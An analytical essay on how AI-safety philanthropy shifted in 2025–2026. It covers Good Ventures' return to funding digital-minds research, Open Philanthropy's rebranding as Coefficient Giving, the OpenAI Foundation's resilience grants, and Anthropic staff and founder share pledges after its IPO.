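Funding for digital minds is the closest thing to a clean test of why donors change what they fund. Good Ventures left the area and returned sixteen months later with the same owners and the same adviser, so a change in who owned the money cannot explain its return. The adviser's staff had wanted to explore the area before Good Ventures ruled it out.

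| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments or evidence raised Good Ventures' opinion of the research | A return to digital minds in particular, with reasons | Evidence accumulated, but three areas reopened together and nobody gave reasons |
| Good Ventures' leaders had more time and energy | A return to many small areas, whatever their subject | Only work related to AI or the long-run future was mentioned |
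| Supporting the field now cost less in reputation and effort | A return after respected institutions and other donors took it up | Anthropic's model card and Longview's consortium came in May, the return in October |
| American politics changed | A return to conservative policy groups only | Those groups and digital minds reopened on the same day |

One problem with the first explanation is that Moskovitz already valued the research in 2024. New evidence could have made him more certain, but a low opinion of it was never his reason for staying away.

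The arrival of other donors should have weakened the case for funding the research on its value alone. Under the formula that Open Philanthropy applied after FTX's collapse, if the consortium doubled the total that donors were expected to spend on the field, the next dollar would do half as much good. Good Ventures would then have had to think the problem more than twice as important as before for the research to look like a better use of money than in 2024. It seems more likely that the other drawbacks of funding the work had shrunk.

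Good Ventures' giving in 2025 suggests that its leaders could handle more than in 2024. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, and that over $200 million of it came from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors gave about $100 million in 2024, which implies that Good Ventures' own giving rose from very roughly $570 million to $800 million. But Good Ventures may have put most of the increase into areas it already knew, as it said in 2024 that it would.

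Good Ventures also stopped funding work on insects, and the Navigation Fund agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect welfare research through 2026. Insect welfare and digital minds therefore both had a replacement donor, yet the October announcement mentioned only digital minds. Moskovitz had thought digital minds research worth doing, but had been unconvinced that money should go to insects instead of larger farm animals. If the only change had been that he had more time, he would have had similar reason to fund insect work again. The comparison is imperfect because the announcement gave only examples of the smaller areas.

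The explanation that fits best is that supporting work he already believed in had fewer drawbacks than before. In 2024 he worried that digital minds research would lead people to think AI safety was mainly about machines becoming conscious. By late 2025 a leading AI company had published its own assessment of the question, and other donors were sharing the public attention and the work of explaining the research. This explanation is inferred from the order of events. The two developments came in the same month, so it is unclear from the record which mattered more. Greater publicity could also have made the subject riskier for him.

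The reopening to conservative policy groups may well have had a separate cause. Berger wrote in early 2025 that governments had been less interested in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor had vetoed a safety bill, discussions in the US Senate had led to no significant law, and a better organised lobby now opposed regulation. Republicans then took control of the White House and both houses of Congress in January 2025. A donor that wanted federal AI legislation had more reason to support people Republicans would listen to, whatever it thought about digital minds.

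The field mainly lost time. Eleven months passed between Good Ventures' announcement in June 2024 and the consortium's first funding call, and researchers waited longer for the money. How much the delay mattered depends on what Open Philanthropy would have done in those months. Its staff wanted to explore the area but had gone no further.

### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. A coefficient is a multiplier, and the organisation hopes to multiply other people's giving. The new name also distinguished it from Good Ventures, because most people had treated the two as the same. Coefficient Giving wrote that it had stayed independent of Good Ventures because it always intended to advise other donors once it could handle the foundation's giving.

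Its programmes became funds that several donors can support. Anyone who wants to give more than $250,000 a year can contribute to a fund and let staff choose the grants. Donors who want to decide for themselves can ask for a custom list of grants. A team of ten managed these relationships. The model had first worked in global health, where twelve partners committed over $125 million to reduce lead poisoning.

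Open Philanthropy's new donors had so far done little to change which AI risks got funded. They had given more than $300 million over about two years, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that this went mostly to global health. Across all causes, donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of Open Philanthropy's funding in 2024 and about a fifth in 2025.

The organisation explained in its October appeal that it usually advised AI donors on their separate giving, rather than pooling their money in a shared fund, because policy groups gain from having several identifiable supporters. Its partnerships team advised over 20 individuals who gave significant sums to AI safety and security. The AI programme nevertheless became one of the new funds in November, so donors can now give separately or through the fund.

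The appeal also acknowledged that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and probably had blind spots. The size of that share depends on what is counted. The appeal put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024, several times the $80 million that *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* found at the three main funds for 2023. Funding grew quickly, but the appeal probably also counted more kinds of work and more donors.

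### Several donors behind one adviser

Open Philanthropy claimed in the appeal that donors who came to it for advice could usually do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant, meaning the last one Good Ventures thought worth making. Taken literally, this means that excellent projects were going without money because the largest donor would not fund them, or because its money was the wrong kind. But Open Philanthropy was trying to attract clients, and it has not published the calculation. The advantage should also shrink as more donors arrive, because the first ones take the best projects.

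Small donors have an advantage partly because many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. If a group will accept at most a share s of its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor lets it accept s / (1 − s) dollars more from Good Ventures. That is one dollar at a limit of 50%, and 67 cents at 40%. A small donor can therefore steer some of Good Ventures' money as well as its own, if Good Ventures wants to give the group more.

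Whether such a donor changes the mix of risks depends on which groups it funds. Suppose it gives $1 million to a technical safety group that Good Ventures had planned to support. Good Ventures can then spend that $1 million elsewhere, and if it chooses another technical safety group, the mix is the same as it would have been without the new donor. If the new donor instead gives the $1 million to a conservative policy group that Good Ventures would have refused to fund, it frees no Good Ventures money and the mix changes. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy warned donors about this problem but had no settled rules for handling it.

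The donors Open Philanthropy advised on AI governance had different preferences from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy told applicants that each of these donors gave far less to the issue than it did, and typically wanted to fund only a narrow subset of the grants it recommended. They usually had other advisers too. Such donors can fund grants that Good Ventures refuses, but they choose from the grants that Open Philanthropy's staff recommend to them. They can therefore fill gaps left by Moskovitz's and Tuna's preferences, but are much less likely to make up for mistakes in the staff's judgement.

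Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made such a mistake. Technical safety research became more useful as AI systems improved, and the organisation conceded that it had been slow to act on this and was "playing catch-up". It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding such work. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded that fund in 2023 to make quick grants with several donors' money. If more donors had funded Open Philanthropy's own list of grants instead, they would probably have been late as well.

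Longview and Zhang's fund are not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which gave Longview some of its early operating money and sends donors to both. Longview can still choose differently, as it did when it built the digital minds consortium while Good Ventures was refusing to fund that area.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) likewise argues that the next group of donors can correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots only if they do not leave their decisions to Coefficient Giving. The news outlet is itself an example of the field's concentrated funding, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

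Separate advisers still handled much less money than Coefficient Giving. The *Bulletin* roughly estimates that in 2025 Coefficient Giving directed $400 million to AI safety, Longview $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $35 million and Macroscopic Ventures $30 million. Coefficient Giving's share was about three-quarters of the four's total, and most of its money still came from Good Ventures.

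## Late 2025 to 2026: the OpenAI Foundation and its programme on "AI resilience"

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured, and its nonprofit parent, which had granted $7.6 million in 2024, took the name OpenAI Foundation and received shares worth about $130 billion. This gave the field a donor with far more wealth than any before it.

### How a small nonprofit became the largest American charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited profit, and most of the work moved there. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), an Associated Press story.

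The nonprofit's board still controlled the business. After the board briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023, OpenAI explored structures that could have weakened or ended that control. Charities, civil rights groups, labour advocates and foundations formed a coalition, Eyes on OpenAI, to press for assets built up for the public to stay in public use. The Chronicle of Philanthropy counted more than 60 member organisations by January 2026. OpenAI negotiated for nearly a year with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

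On 28 October 2025, the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and received a stake of about 26%, with more shares to come if the company's value reached a certain milestone. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Taylor (2025) explained in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation would pay for its philanthropy from this stake, so it will have more to give if the company does well.

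The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. These figures come from its first tax filing since the restructuring, which the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. The total puts the foundation ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. According to the newspaper, the value has almost certainly risen since, as investors have paid more for OpenAI shares.

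Very little of this can be spent quickly. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public but had not settled on a date, Inside Philanthropy reported. The law does not require the foundation to spend quickly either. It still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, and public charities have no general minimum payout. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which for this one would be more than $8 billion.

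In March 2026 the foundation pledged at least $1 billion over the following year, most of it for purposes other than AI risk. $1 billion is about 0.6% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025 and two and a half times what Coefficient Giving directed to AI safety that year.

### Who decides

Unlike Good Ventures, the OpenAI Foundation does its own grantmaking. Its employees find the grants, and its board makes the final decisions. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the work on resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, formerly a managing director at Coefficient Giving, runs the work on disease. In March the foundation was still looking for an executive director.

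The board also has a power over AI risk that no other donor in this history has had, because it controls a leading AI developer. The board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, oversees safety practices at both the company and the foundation. In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, one of the Future Fund's larger AI grantees. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also sit on the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation specified that he would be a non-voting observer there.

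Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, told the Associated Press that people tend to look at how the money is used, but that it is equally important whether the company's product serves humanity. A committee that delays the release of one dangerous model might reduce risk more than years of grants, but a table of grants would not show that influence. Critics worry most about how closely the foundation's governance ties it to the company.

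### What "AI resilience" covers

In October, Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to two themes, "health and curing diseases" and "technical solutions to AI resilience". He compared resilience to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet and now protects power grids, hospitals and banks. He gave no deadline and did not divide the sum between the themes. At $1 billion a year, spending the full sum would take 25 years, or longer if some of each year's money goes to other causes.

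The fullest definition of AI resilience came in the spring of 2026, when Zaremba described it in *Resilience in the age of AI* as the "ecosystem approach" needed to reduce AI's risks so that society can get the most from its benefits. He argues that fire and electricity became safe through many layers of protection, such as building codes, fire departments, insulated wires and independent testing laboratories, and that AI needs similar layers within years instead of decades.

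Zaremba chose four areas to begin with:

- **Biological threats.** The programme favours defences that work against any pathogen, including one nobody has seen before. Examples are early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. It also aims to make dangerous expertise and materials harder to obtain.
- **Cyber attacks.** Large companies can pay for their own security, so the money should go mainly to important institutions with fewer resources.
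- **AI model safety.** This covers whether models are truthful, reliable and aligned with what people intend. Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and further research on alignment.
- **Young people.** The foundation plans to pay for independent research on how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships.

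The programme combines misuse, misalignment and a societal harm, but does not include digital minds. Zaremba regards the economic effects of AI as part of resilience too, but the foundation gave them a separate programme because of their scale. The term "resilience" has widened since October 2025, when the theme was "technical solutions", and now covers studies of how chatbots affect teenagers.

Zaremba also explained that OpenAI's early team thought that whether AI benefits society depended primarily on solving the technical problem of alignment. He still calls alignment critical, but now thinks it is "only one part of the puzzle", because society also needs to adapt as AI spreads.

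The comparison with fire and electricity supports this better for some risks than for others. Cities could improve their wiring after fatal accidents because each accident was limited. If a misaligned AI system caused a catastrophe that people could not recover from, there would be no chance to improve the defences afterwards. But some defences, such as a network that detects new pathogens early, would help whether a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an AI system had released the pathogen. Money for biological defence therefore offers some protection against misalignment, even though it does not make AI systems easier to control.

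### Misalignment research, and research on OpenAI itself

The foundation says it intends to fund alignment research, but it has been slow to publish evidence that it is doing so. In the spring Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants and would name the recipients soon. On 23 November the ten newest announcements on its website covered cities, farmers, health data and community groups, and none named a resilience grantee.

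One grant that is public in some detail gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that the Future Fund and Tallinn had supported with much smaller sums, to expand its early-warning system for new pathogens. The grant grew out of conversations that began while Zaremba still worked for OpenAI and continued after he moved to the foundation. SecureBio argues that the world will soon need defences that do not depend on any single AI company's safeguards. If the grant is part of the $130 million, it accounts for about 13%.

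SecureBio, another grantee, has one division that detects pathogens and another that tests AI models from several companies, including OpenAI, for biological risks. The foundation's grant, funded by its OpenAI shares, pays for the detection work and not the model testing. SecureBio told the foundation that the grant would not influence what it says about OpenAI's models, and reports that the foundation agreed. If the foundation carries out its plan to fund independent institutions that assess model safety, it will be paying people to examine a company it owns a quarter of.

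The nonprofit's earlier record on funding misalignment work is mixed. In 2024 it gave $950,000, about 12% of its total for the year, to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's word for aligning systems much more capable than people. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it also gave $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute. In 2025 the nonprofit gave about $41 million, of which $40.5 million went to community groups. That left at most about half a million dollars for everything else, so misalignment's share fell close to zero while total giving grew more than fivefold. With so few grants, a single award can change these percentages a lot, but the drop came before the foundation had published any argument for caring less about misalignment.

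### The sums, by theme

The 2025 figure comes from the foundation's tax filing, which ends on 31 December 2025. A larger figure, $1 billion of approved grants, covers a later period. It appears in 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from 4 December that draws on the New York Times. According to the report, the foundation approved the grants in "the past eight months", roughly April to early December 2026, and has paid out several hundred million dollars. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* by 理财随手记 (2026), an AI-generated article published the same day, wrongly dates the $1 billion to the eight months before 2026, when the foundation was giving almost nothing.

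The foundation's announcements account for only part of the $1 billion.

| Programme | Sum | Stage | AI risk addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease (April 2026) | $100M | Grants | None |
| Public health data (September 2026) | over $125M | Grants | None |
| AI resilience (spring 2026) | over $130M | Grants in preparation when announced | Misuse, misalignment, harm to young people |
| Jobs and the economy (May 2026) | $250M | Budget | Societal harms |
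| People-First AI Fund (December 2025 to October 2026) | $100M | Grants | Few directly |
| City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation (October 2026) | $50M from both | Open call | None |

The 2026 grants in the table total about $415 million, excluding the jobs budget and the city partnership. Health received 54% of that and resilience 31%. Even if the foundation has approved the entire jobs budget and pays all of the $50 million for cities, nearly $300 million of the $1 billion has no published theme. That remainder could include a large award for alignment research or another disease programme.

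The health grants have little to do with AI risk. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue in *Public Data for Health* that AI has begun to produce new results in fields such as mathematics, where people can check an answer without new observations, but that medicine needs more data. A single institution seldom has enough reason to pay for data that everyone can use. One grantee will test how well AI predicts the way a drug moves through the body. Another will try to obtain and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, so that later researchers can learn from them.

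The People-First AI Fund gives community groups money to spend as they like. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $40.5 million awarded to 208 groups in December 2025 and $9.5 million more in June 2026. In October a second round gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. Recipients include a California legal aid office testing AI for client intake and a Nashville jazz workshop that wants to make its concert recordings searchable. Grantees can choose any AI product or none, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Most of this work helps people use AI, so counting it as funding to address societal harms would greatly overstate the foundation's concern with those harms.

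The jobs programme is easier to count as AI-risk funding. The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*, which relays a Reuters report, describes plans to study how AI changes employment, help people already losing work and look for fairer ways to share the gains. The foundation intends to run some of these projects itself. The $250 million budget is nearly twice the resilience total and about two and a half times the Humanity AI coalition's average yearly pledge.

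If the foundation spends the whole jobs budget and divides $130 million equally among the four resilience areas, model safety would receive $32.5 million, or less than 9% of $380 million for AI risk. The equal division is a guess, and the only grant with a published sum went to biosecurity. But the foundation would have to put most of its resilience money into alignment for misalignment to reach a third of the total. On present plans, its growth shifts the overall mix of funding towards societal harms and misuse, and leaves existing alignment grants unchanged.

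### What the company gives

Some OpenAI funding comes from the company rather than the foundation. In February 2026 the company committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a global fund for independent research on misaligned AI, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. This is a clearer commitment to misalignment research than any grant the foundation had published by late November. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research* reports that "the start-up" gave a grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit and one of about 14 recipients, for an international system that would flag biological threats from AI. It is unclear whether the foundation or the company is paying.

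In September 2026 the company made a $1 billion offer of subsidised access to its own products for cyber defence, which is easy to confuse with the foundation's $1 billion. A hospital that accepts the offer can use OpenAI's models more cheaply, but cannot spend the subsidy on a security engineer or a competitor's software. The offer may prevent attacks, but it can also win customers, and it costs the company less than $1 billion if serving them costs less than the normal price. If it were counted as philanthropy, it would exceed everything the foundation had announced for AI risk and make cyber misuse appear to be the best-funded risk in the field.

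### Where the themes came from

The foundation's legal mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This is too broad to explain the choice, since the mission was the same in 2024, when the nonprofit funded alignment research at Berkeley, and in 2025, when it funded almost only community groups.

The attorneys general shaped how much money the foundation has and who controls it. Published accounts of their agreement with OpenAI cover the nonprofit's authority and its oversight of safety. None mentions a condition that the foundation fund disease research or resilience, though the two offices might have discussed one in private.

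Outside advice influenced the community grants more clearly. In 2025 OpenAI convened a temporary commission, whose members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, to advise the nonprofit on its giving. The commission, which could not bind the board, recommended giving the nonprofit much more money and consulting communities extensively about how AI affects them. The People-First AI Fund follows the spirit of that advice.

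Staff from other grantmakers arrived too late to choose the main themes. The foundation announced Trefethen's appointment in March 2026, five months after the board had picked health, though he has since decided much of what that theme means in practice. He is the only prominent recruit from Coefficient Giving, and he works on disease. Zaremba came from OpenAI and published his four areas within about three months of taking over resilience, so his judgement probably mattered more there. Christiano joined the board after Zaremba had published them.

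The later additions to the programme are consistent with public concern about AI. In March 2026 an Associated Press article in Fortune (2026) listed complaints that data centres were raising electricity bills, lawsuits that blamed chatbots for mental health crises, and criticism of the use of AI in war. The foundation took up job losses and mental health, especially children's, but has no programme on electricity prices or military use. Zaremba's stated test, that a risk be large and near, does not obviously exclude either, and work on either would raise awkward questions about OpenAI's own business.

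Zaremba published his reasons before the resilience grants were made, which is some evidence that those reasons guided the grants. He did not say what had changed the team's mind about alignment, or when. The board had already adopted resilience in October 2025, so his post may explain a decision that others had made. Whatever the reason for the change, it affected more money because of the restructuring. The nonprofit had $14 million at the start of 2025, so the same change then could have moved only a few million dollars.

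## 2026: Anthropic's founders and staff become donors

One board controls OpenAI's philanthropic wealth through the OpenAI Foundation, whereas at Anthropic the seven founders, a few thousand employees and the company itself will each decide what to give. Nearly everything they have to give is Anthropic stock. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. By then the founders had pledged 80% of their wealth, staff had pledged shares that the company would match, and Anthropic had put 5% of its stock into a fund for public purposes. At the sale price these commitments are worth about $250 billion, over 600 times what Coefficient Giving directed to AI safety in 2025. Very little of the $250 billion has reached a charity that can spend it.

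The new donors come partly from the same circle as the old ones, and some of Anthropic's founders were thinking about charity before AI made them rich. In an Associated Press story, Jared Kaplan recalls a car journey he and Dario Amodei spent discussing which charitable causes could do the most good, when both were doctoral students. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and another founder, Jack Clark, have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, Transformer reported. Holden Karnofsky, who announced Open Philanthropy's funding pause after FTX collapsed, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

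### From a share to a grant

Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares that vest, or become fully theirs, over time. An employee who wants to donate starts by pledging some shares to charity, which at this stage is only a promise. About half the staff take part in this programme, according to the Fortune article *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

Anthropic matches employees' donations of vested shares, adding three shares for each one that longer-serving staff give and one for each that newer staff give. According to *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, a report on the cryptocurrency news site Protos, the one-for-one rate applies to anyone whose offer letter came on or after 17 May 2024. The matching shares are Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its IPO, these have no vote but otherwise carry the same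 rights as the Class A shares that the public buys. They generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an outsider.

Donors can put their shares into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account run by an organisation called a sponsor. Anthropic works with several sponsors, including Daffy. The donor gives up the shares permanently, the sponsor sells them when it can, and the donor later recommends grants from the proceeds. American law does not require these accounts to pay out a minimum amount each year.

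In this invented example, one employee joined in 2022 and another in 2025. Each donates 10,000 shares, and the company matches both gifts in full.

| | Joined in 2022 | Joined in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's shares | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Company's shares | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Shares in the account | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Value at $87.64, the price on 23 November 2026 | $3.5M | $1.75M |
| Cash if the sponsor sells at $60 in June 2027 | $2.4M | $1.2M |
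| Cash if it sells at $120 instead | $4.8M | $2.4M |
| First grant, to an AI safety group | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Left in the account after a sale at $60 | $2.1M | $0.9M |

The first employee gives up shares worth about $876,000 and directs four times that amount to charity. If she never carries out her pledge, charity loses four shares for each one she keeps. The safety group gets nothing until the sponsor has sold the shares and she has recommended a grant. The size of the account depends on the price at which the shares are sold, and later changes in Anthropic's share price don't affect it.

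Staff who donate shares choose which causes receive them, and the company's matching shares go to the same causes.

### The sums after the flotation

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested to investors. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $87.64 on Monday 23 November.

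| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $87.64 | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | about 1,360M | $113B | $119B | Promised; the founders can withdraw |
| Staff pledges | about 240M | $20B | $21B | Mostly promised |
| Company match | over 550M | $46B | $49B | Reserved; about 28M shares transferred |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847M | $70B | $74B | Held by a subsidiary of Anthropic |

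The founders' row is based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder has between 241 million and 245 million shares, and 80% of their combined shares is worth about $113 billion at the offer price. The Associated Press gives $112 billion. Anthropic describes the pledges in the filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

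The figures for staff are less certain. TechCrunch, a technology news site, estimated that staff had pledged $23 billion and that the company would add $53 billion in matching donations, at a share price of about $95. The matching figure has a firm basis, because UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays the estimate, says that Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September. At $95 those shares are worth a little over $52 billion.

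TechCrunch's $23 billion estimate is harder to check, because the reserve doesn't show how many of the pledges came from longer-serving staff. The total would be about 183 million shares, worth $17 billion at $95 each, if longer-serving staff made every pledge, and 550 million shares, worth $52 billion, if newer staff did. The estimate implies that about two-thirds of the pledged shares belong to longer-serving staff, who earn the higher match. That is plausible, because early employees received their stock when it was cheap and probably hold more of it. If half of the roughly 5,300 employees took part, the estimate also implies an average pledge of between $8 million and $9 million.

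Anthropic counts roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to the public good, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The four rows add up to just under 18%. Pledges made since September may account for some of the difference.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the fourth source, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, on 18 October. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026).

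The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns entirely. An American charity must use its assets for charitable purposes, but a subsidiary like this can invest, donate or hand out cash as its owner chooses. Anthropic said it chose this structure for that flexibility. Anthropic also keeps final control of the money, and no charity has a claim on it. The company has promised more detail on how it will govern the fund but has not said when the fund will start to pay out.

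Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. TechCrunch reports that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the board could first add shares at $124.50. At that price, the fund's existing 847 million shares would be worth about $105 billion, and another 2%, or about 339 million shares, would bring the total to $148 billion. A 50% rise in the share price could therefore more than double the fund's value from $70 billion. The rule as announced only adds shares, and the board can decline to add them.

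That gives some influence to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose independent trustees can elect a majority of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, as a global health leader.

### Giving without losing control

Founders normally lose votes when they give away shares, which is a reason to delay donating. Anthropic's founders don't have this reason, because a company they jointly own holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, however few other shares they keep.

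The fund's shares have no vote either. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that staff who pledge even gain some influence. Anthropic gives employees special Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no financial rights, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. An employee might therefore pledge partly for the votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. So at least some stock had reached charities before the flotation while he kept its votes.

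These rules make large gifts more likely. They also mean that a charity with a great deal of Anthropic stock would have almost no say in how the company behaves, whereas the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI.

### Promised, transferred, sellable, spent

Most of the $250 billion has been pledged but not yet transferred. The clearest evidence of a completed transfer is in Anthropic's third-quarter accounts. Employees donated shares in August, and Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for its match. It settled this in October with about 28 million Class N shares, roughly a twentieth of the number it had reserved for pledges. Depending on the mix of matching rates, the employees' own gifts were between 9 million and 28 million shares, or about $0.7 billion to $2 billion at the price the board used.

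Anthropic has also transferred the 847 million shares in the Public Benefit Fund, but only to its own subsidiary. Adding them to the August gifts, which the donors can't take back, would be misleading.

A charity that has received shares may still be unable to sell them. Existing shareholders agreed to lock-ups, which forbid them to sell for a period after the flotation so that heavy selling does not depress the price. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the stages in which the restrictions end. Up to 316 million shares became eligible for sale on the first trading day and up to 1.6 billion within 76 days. The largest release, up to 3 billion, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day, 17 May 2027, whichever is earlier. These totals include shares held by former employees and some outside investors as well as current staff.

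Current staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that most of them must then use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait 60 days after making the plan before their first sale. The plans reduce the temptation to trade on inside information, but also slow down anyone who wants to sell shares and donate the cash.

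The Associated Press reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so their pledges cannot become donations before then. The founders must wait longest, up to 365 days, although they can sell part of their holdings after about 180. Most of their pledge is unlikely to fund anything before late 2027.

### What the money has paid for

The largest gifts so far have come from Anthropic itself, not from its founders' and employees' pledges. The company had committed about $440 million by late November.

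| Recipient or programme | Sum | Purpose | AI risk addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-market research | $200M | To study and address AI's effects on workers | Societal harms |
| Claude Corps | $150M | To place early-career workers in nonprofits and help them use AI | None directly |
| Public First Action | $40M | To campaign for AI safeguards | Potentially misuse and misalignment |
| San Francisco Foundation | $50M | To support Bay Area nonprofits through 2027 | None |

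The Public Benefit Fund appears not to have committed any money by late November. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions the $200 million for research on workers as money the company had already committed, then argues that the problem may need bolder approaches, which the fund could pay for. UA.News, following TechCrunch, instead calls the $200 million the fund's first commitment. The sum is close to the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million jobs budget, and each company's largest announced commitment on an AI risk concerned employment.

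Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic pays the Claude Corps fellows and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each, plus free credits to use Claude, its AI model. Grants to 400 hosts would total only $4 million, so most of the $150 million must go on the fellows' pay and other costs. Like the OpenAI Foundation's community grants, the programme mainly helps people use AI, though it may also bring Anthropic customers.

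Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026 and had raised the total to $40 million by November, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving directed to AI safety in 2025. The group works with both parties and supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation, including Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, and Valeria Foushee, a member of Congress from North Carolina. Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts, so any further political money will have to come from elsewhere in its budget.

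None of the $440 million pays outside researchers to work on misalignment. Anthropic says it does most of the work on its mission in-house, including research on AI safety and on how models work internally, because that research also has commercial value. Counting only its gifts therefore greatly understates its spending on misalignment and makes the company look more concerned with jobs than its research budget would suggest.

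Less is known about what employees have given. By March 2026 they had donated $401,250 to campaigns supporting Bores, Foushee and two other candidates, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, according to campaign finance records compiled by Transformer. The company match is for gifts to charity, so it would not have applied to these donations. Press accounts of the flotation do not name any AI safety nonprofit that has received staff shares. Some may have received them without this being public, because donor-advised funds can make grants without disclosing whose account the money came from. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism.

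Other early gifts are unrelated to AI. The first $500,000 from the San Francisco commitment went to a food bank, a winter shelter, the charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children.

The expected money has already influenced other donors. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected considerably more future funding for that kind of work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, secured investment to supply many more of them with the mobile phones they need to receive it. Jeff Kaufman, who directs the pathogen-detection work at SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that a donor's money does more good now than later if large sums are about to arrive. When FTX failed, Open Philanthropy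 applied the same reasoning to a fall in expected funding. Its forecast of FTX's giving had been badly wrong.

### Forecasts of yearly giving

The most widely quoted forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In a May 2026 blog post, she estimated that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. That would be an increase of about 6% on the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025.

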